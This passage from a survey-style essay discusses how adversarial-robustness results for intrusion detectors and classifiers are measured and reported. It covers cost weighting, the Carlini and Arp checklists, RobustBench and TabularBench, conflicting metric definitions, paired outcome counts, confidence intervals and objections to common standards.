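Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, likewise treat costs as specific to each site. They warn that trying to put an exact figure on every cost is usually misleading, and recommend relative sizes instead. In their scheme, an attack that gains full control of a machine does 100 units of damage and a simple network scan does 2. Responding to the scan costs 5, more than the damage it does, so it is better to log it without responding. A single C for all attacks would hide this difference.

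Lee and colleagues also report no strong correlation between a model's error rate and its cost. Their published figures don't support this well. When the models respond only to attacks worth the expense, the correlation across the six models is about 0.9, although the model with the fewest errors did not have the lowest cost.

Researchers who don't know the costs can test a range of them. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026), a simulation study, recalculated expected cost for 144 combinations of costs, attack rates and the effectiveness of human review. The method with the lowest expected cost was always one of the study's own, but which one varied. Waiting six hours before deciding was best in 113 combinations, although the cost model assigned no cost to waiting. According to the study, deciding immediately would be better if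 each hour of an ongoing attack did even 0.4% to 0.8% of the damage of a missed attack.

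## Proposals for how results should be reported

Most proposals for better reporting ask researchers to publish more about each test. Some are checklists of what a paper should state, and others are benchmarks that test every model against the same attack. A combined score, by contrast, gives readers less information than the separate results.

### Checklists

The checklist by Carlini and colleagues begins with the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Researchers should then report accuracy without an attack, design attacks for the specific defence, plot success against the perturbation budget, and list the settings of every attack. They should also publish their code and the trained model.

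Several items test the attack itself. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and a larger budget should raise the success rate. Doubling the number of steps should not change the result; if it does, the attack had not finished searching. With an unlimited budget, success should reach 100%, since the attacker can at least turn the input into a real example of the other class. This last check needs adjusting for intrusion detection, because an attacker who could change every feature could always copy a benign flow, but the result would no longer be an attack. If only working attacks count, success may level off below 100% even when the search is perfect.

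Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically. They expect that some useless defences would pass every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences do not.

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe ten common pitfalls. They looked for these pitfalls in 30 papers from leading security conferences, four of which concern network intrusion detection. Every paper had at least three. More than half had, at least in part, an unsuitable performance measure, and more than half had an inappropriate threat model. Arp and colleagues recommend setting thresholds on separate validation data, reporting precision and recall, discussing false alarms relative to the amount of benign traffic, and assuming an attacker who adapts to the defence.

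In one of Arp and colleagues' experiments on Android malware, taking the malware from a different app store lowered recall from 96.4% to 84.6%, but accuracy only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Even so, they do not recommend a general set of measures, because the right choice depends on the application.

Debatty (2025), in *Towards comparable and reusable research*, endorses the more specific recommendations of a master's thesis that reviewed 86 studies of intrusion detection. Under these recommendations, every study should report the detection rate, false alarm rate, precision and F1, with confidence intervals or significance tests. It should also include at least one adversarial test and report how far performance falls. The recommendations do not specify how to measure that fall, so a study could report the 10,000-flow example as a 3.5-point drop in accuracy or a 38.9% drop in recall.

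Still, these four measures contain more information than they seem to. With recall R, false alarm rate F and precision P,

prevalence = P·F / [P·F + R·(1 − P)]

In the example, this gives the correct 10%. If a paper reports the four measures both before and during the attack, a reader can calculate accuracy and all the drops. However, rounding can make this calculation very imprecise. A false alarm rate printed as 1% could be between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the prevalence between 5% and 14%. The four measures also don't show how many flows the detector newly catches, so they give only a range for the conditional attack success rate (ASR). Publishing the counts solves both problems.

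### RobustBench

Image researchers have gone further and agreed on a standard test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up public leaderboards with fixed limits on how much an attacker may change an image. In the best-known setting, the attacker may change each pixel of a small image by up to 8/255 of its range. The test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. Croce and colleagues run the test themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. If someone finds a more damaging attack, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy.

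They exclude models that behave randomly, models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, and models whose gradients are generally zero, because standard attacks can fail on these models even when they aren't robust. The gradient rule would exclude most of the tree-based detectors in this field. A decision tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A leaderboard for intrusion detectors would need a different standard attack for random forests and similar models, such as a query-based search or the exact solver that Zaro used.

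RobustBench calculates robust accuracy over all test images. Since the attacker may also leave an image alone, every image that the model already misclassified counts as an error. The conditional ASR is therefore 1 minus robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. These are the top four models on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes:

| Rank | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy | Conditional ASR (derived) |
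|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 75.13% | 42.25% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 83.08% | 41.80% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 73.85% | 39.18% | 46.9% |

The third and fourth models would swap places if the leaderboard used the conditional ASR. The third classifies more images correctly both with and without an attack, so its current rank is easier to defend.

*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, although its CIFAR-100 leaderboard has only 38 entries, none dated later than 2024. It also notes that RobustBench lists only models built to resist attacks. Readers need ordinary models for comparison to see how much those defences reduce clean accuracy, and *VanillaBench* supplies them. A study that proposes a defence for an intrusion detector should likewise report results for the same detector without the defence.

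### TabularBench

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is the nearest equivalent for network data. It covers more than 200 versions of five deep-learning designs on five datasets, three of which concern security: botnet traffic, malware and phishing links. The attack combines a gradient method with a genetic algorithm, both designed to keep altered examples within the rules of the data. The botnet dataset has 360 such rules, including limits on packet size. An altered example that breaks a rule counts as a failed attempt.

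Simonetto and colleagues found that ignoring such rules makes models look more robust than they are. For models with ordinary training, robustness to an unconstrained attack did not predict robustness to one that obeyed the rules. This supports building the rules into the attack, as the benchmark does, instead of only discarding invalid results afterwards.

Some of the results for botnet traffic are:

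| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | Ordinary | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| VIME | Ordinary | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| VIME | Adversarial | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| TabNet | Ordinary | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | Adversarial | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The two accuracy columns appear to be recall before and under attack. Only 0.7% of the dataset is malicious and the attack alters only malicious examples, so accuracy over all traffic could not fall by more than 0.7 points. The robust accuracy must therefore cover malicious examples only. The attack starts from those that the model classified correctly, but the examples it had already missed apparently stay in the denominator, since TabTransformer lost nothing under attack and still scores 95.3% rather than 100%.

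In the last row, the attack causes no drop, but only because the model hardly detects anything to begin with. Simonetto and colleagues leave such collapsed models out of their main figures. High scores in the table are also ambiguous. On phishing links, TabNet with adversarial training scored 99.5% on clean data and 91.8% under attack, which could describe either an excellent detector or one that flags nearly everything. Precision and the Matthews correlation coefficient would distinguish the two, but they are in an appendix.

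The benchmark leaves out tree-based models and limits changes only by straight-line distance. It operates in feature space, so it cannot confirm that an attack still works. Uptake seems modest so far, as an undated count on the Luxembourg Institute of Health's research portal lists four citations for *TabularBench*.

### Definitions in official guidance and software

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), is also meant to give the field a common language. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues write that results are "routinely incomparable" because reliable benchmarks are lacking. They call for standardised benchmarks and for comparing defences on both accuracy and robustness. The glossary defines "adversarial example" and the area under the curve, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, but it has no entry for attack success rate or robust accuracy.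 The guidance is voluntary, and NIST lists the March 2025 edition as final.

A researcher may use whatever definition comes with the testing software. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing image models, defines "robust" accuracy as accuracy on all samples after the attack, and "adversarial" accuracy as accuracy after the attack on only the samples that the model classified correctly before it. Holistic AI's *Metrics* uses the same definition of adversarial accuracy, which equals 1 minus the conditional ASR.

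Applied to the 1,000 malicious flows in the example, the definitions give three different results:

| Source | Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | Robust accuracy | 540 / 1,000 | 54% |
| HEART | Robust accuracy | 550 / 1,000 | 55% |
| HEART and Holistic AI | Adversarial accuracy | 540 / 900 | 60% |

The first two differ because of the ten flows that the detector missed in their original form but caught after the attack altered them. HEART counts these flows as correct, but they are errors under the definition from Croce and colleagues because the attacker could have sent them unaltered.

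HEART's documentation also suggests subtracting either measure from clean accuracy to see how well a model withstands an attack. This works for robust accuracy, where the difference is 90 − 55 = 35 points. For adversarial accuracy, the subtraction mixes two denominators. If the attack changed no predictions, adversarial accuracy would be 100% and the "drop" would be 90 − 100 = −10 points.

Holistic AI also measures empirical robustness, the average size of the successful changes relative to the size of the original inputs. A higher score is meant to indicate a more robust model. But if no change succeeds, there is nothing to average, and the score is 0 according to the documentation. A detector that no attack evades therefore gets the lowest possible score. A paper that uses a toolkit's measure should print its formula as well as its name.

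### Eight counts

Definitions matter much less if a paper publishes the outcomes for each flow before and during the attack. For a detector with two classes, there are eight counts. In the 10,000-flow example, they are:

| | Alert both times | Alert before only | Alert under attack only | No alert either time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | A = 540 | B = 360 | C = 10 | D = 90 |
| Benign | E = 90 | F = 0 | G = 0 | H = 8,910 |

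Let M = A + B + C + D be the number of malicious flows and N the number of all flows. Then:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | M / N | 10% |
| Recall before | (A + B) / M | 90% |
| Recall under attack | (A + C) / M | 55% |
| Conditional ASR | B / (A + B) | 40% |
| Unconditional ASR | (B + D) / M | 45% |
| Evasion increase rate | (B − C) / (A + B) | 38.9% |
| Fooling rate, all flows | (B + C + F + G) / N | 3.7% |
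| False alarm rate before | (E + F) / (N − M) | 1% |
| False alarm rate under attack | (E + G) / (N − M) | 1% |
| Accuracy drop | (B − C + G − F) / N | 3.5 points |

The same counts give both confusion matrices, from which a reader can calculate the drops in precision, F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient. The benign row is worth publishing even if the attacker leaves benign traffic alone, because zeros for F and G would show that the attack did not affect that traffic indirectly, for instance through features that depend on neighbouring connections.

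Measures based on the detector's scores, such as the Probability Decline Rate, can only be computed if the scores themselves are reported. If the detector also names the type of intrusion, the table needs a column for each label. A file with one row per flow and one column per adversarial attack would cover both cases, and readers could also use it to calculate the share of flows for which at least one attack succeeds.

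Pairing also requires a unit that exists in both tests. When the password-guessing tool in the study by Verkerken and colleagues opened a new connection for every guess, one flow became about six, and no single new flow corresponded to the old one. A researcher could pair whole runs of the tool and, for example, count a run as detected if it raises at least one alert. The paper would have to state this rule, because a run with six flows gives the detector six chances to raise an alert.

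### A minimum record

The counts record the outcome of an attack, but not the attacker's effort or whether the altered traffic was usable. The next table combines the proposals into a minimum record. "Added" marks details that none of the proposals explicitly requires, but whose omission would have made the results in earlier examples misleading.

| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The eight counts | Clean accuracy from Carlini and colleagues, false alarms from Debatty; pairing added |
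| Threshold | Its value and the data used to choose it | Separate validation data from Arp and colleagues; value added |
| Success event | Which wrong answers count, and how many tries the attacker gets | Attacker's goal from Carlini and colleagues; tries added |
| Prevalence | The malicious share of the test set, and of the intended network if known | Arp and colleagues |
| Effort | Budget, distance measure, feature scaling and queries | Budget curve from Carlini and colleagues, queries from HEART; scaling added |
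| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model, features, training data and defences | Carlini and colleagues, Arp and colleagues |
| Validity | The rules checked, how invalid attempts count, and whether the attack still works | Rules from Simonetto and colleagues; test of the attack's effect added |
| Breakdown | Results for each attack and each class of traffic, and the share of flows beaten by at least one attack | Combined share from Carlini and colleagues; breakdown by class added |
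| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals and the number of training runs | Intervals from Debatty; number of runs added |
| Attack settings | All parameters, the code and the library version | Parameters and code from Carlini and colleagues; version added |

Carlini and colleagues mention that altered malware must keep its malicious behaviour, but their checklist has no item for testing this. A checklist for intrusion detection should include one, because in some studies most of the successful evasions could not have come from real traffic.

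The record can be short. Two sentences would cover the outcomes in the example: "Under attack, the detector missed 360 of the 900 malicious flows it had caught before, but it caught 10 of the 100 it had missed. The same 90 of 9,000 benign flows triggered false alarms in both tests." Most of the other items take one sentence each.

### How precise a success rate is

A success rate from a small test can be far from the rate that a larger test would give. If p is the measured rate and n the number of independent attempts, the usual margin of error at 95% confidence is

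1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

If researchers repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. For some of the results above, the margins are:

| Result | Attempts | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 62.0%, unconditional ASR on digit images (Coutinho and colleagues) | 200 | ±6.7 points |
| 81.35%, conditional ASR of PGD on volume features (Espindola and colleagues) | 4,788 | ±1.1 points |
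| 40%, conditional ASR in the 10,000-flow example | 900 | ±3.2 points |
| 40.8%, robust accuracy of VIME on botnet traffic (Simonetto and colleagues) | About 400 | ±4.8 points |

The last margin assumes that the attack covered every botnet example in the test set, which has about 55,000 examples in all. So even a large test set can give an imprecise ASR if few of its flows are malicious.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Hossain and Moriano's ASR of 100% came from only six messages, yet the formula gives it a margin of zero. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution puts the true rate between 54% and 100%.

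Paired counts also make the estimate of a drop more precise. In the example, recall fell by 35 points. From the two recall figures alone, a reader would have to treat the tests as independent and would get a margin of ±3.6 points. With the pairs, the margin is

1.96 × √[(B + C) − (B − C)² / M] / M = ±3.1 points

All these margins assume that the attempts are independent, but flows from a single command often are not. If the 1,000 malicious flows came from 20 commands and the detector always classified every flow from a command the same way, the unconditional ASR of 45% would be based on 20 independent results, and its margin would be about ±22 points instead of ±3.1. Researchers can avoid false precision by calculating the interval over commands or separate attack runs.

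### Variation between training runs

The intervals also treat the trained detector as fixed. Neural networks start from random weights and usually see their training data in random order, so training the same design again gives a slightly different detector with different weak points. Many attacks also have random starting points, so Croce and colleagues also report how much AutoAttack's results vary between random seeds.

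Suppose a researcher trains the example detector five times and attacks each version with the same 1,000 malicious flows. The unconditional ASRs are 36%, 41%, 45%, 48% and 55%. Their mean is 45% and their standard deviation is 7.2 points, which gives a margin of about ±8.9 points for the average over training runs. A researcher who trained only the third version would report 45% ± 3.1 points. Using a million malicious flows would reduce that margin to ±0.1 points, but it would still not measure how much the ASR varies between training runs.

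The narrower interval is the right one for the owner of a detector already in use, who needs the ASR for only that version. A claim that one training method is more robust than another requires several runs of each, because a difference of five points could easily come from the random seed.

Evaluations are harder to repeat with live attacks. Milenkoski, Vieira and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Computer Intrusion Detection Systems*, note that evaluations usually need several runs for statistical significance, but running attacks can crash the target machine or leave it unstable, and restoring it to the same state each time can be slow. Recorded traffic is much easier to replay, although the recorded victim cannot react to the altered packets. A reasonable compromise is to retrain and test the detector many times on recordings and run fewer live attacks to check that the evasions work.

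### Objections to a common standard

One objection to a common standard is that detectors face different attackers, so it would force unsuitable tests on some of them. Carlini and colleagues partly agree, saying that a spam filter whose attacker cannot see the model needs a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system, and that nobody could write a definitive list of experiments. This is a good argument against requiring a single attack or budget, but a weak one against the minimum record, in which researchers describe the attacker they chose. The eight counts mean the same thing whether that attacker edits features or sends packets.

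Lorenz and colleagues give evidence that results from a fixed setting can be misleading. They argue that RobustBench's budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large because even simple tampering detectors flag the altered images, and that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones. In one of their tests, doubling the images' height and width cut a tampering detector's miss rate from 11% to 4% for AutoAttack, but only from 53% to 48% for DeepFool. An intrusion-detection benchmark with one budget and one old dataset would probably have similar problems, so its results should not replace tests on the network where a detector will run.

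A fixed benchmark also encourages developers to tune their models to it. MeanSparse, the second-placed model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, shows how this can distort results, intentionally or not. Its developers added a component to the first-placed model, which appeared to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%. An attack designed to get around components without useful gradients then reduced it to 42.25%, slightly below the best known figure for the original model.

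RobustBench publishes both figures and ranks models by the lower one. This only works if someone carries out the extra attack. Croce and colleagues write that an earlier site, RobustML, depended entirely on outside evaluations and did not receive enough of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. A benchmark for intrusion detection would therefore need people to maintain it, replace old traffic and test the leading entries with new attacks. *TabArena*, a benchmark for ordinary prediction on tabular data, has a team of maintainers for this reason. As a simpler precaution, Arp and colleagues suggest testing on recent data alongside the well-known public datasets.

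The objection that fuller reporting takes time seems weak for the counts, because a researcher who has tested a detector before and during an attack already has every outcome and only has to save the results by flow instead of keeping the totals. When Arp and colleagues surveyed researchers whose papers they had examined, 62% of respondents said that unsuitable performance measures were easy to avoid, although only 49 of the 135 people contacted replied.

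Other parts of the record require designing an attack for each new defence, running altered attacks on real equipment and training a detector several times, which can take longer than the original experiment. Vassilev and colleagues say that evaluations of new defences are often less rigorous than they should be, partly because adversarial testing is difficult. A small team could reasonably skip live attacks if it limited its claim to feature space, or train the detector only once if it made no claim about the training method.

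Publishing code and models also means that one author does some of the work that many readers would otherwise repeat. Carlini and colleagues mention a group that re-examined a set of published defences and spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. With the original models and the outcome for each flow, the group could have started with the attacks.
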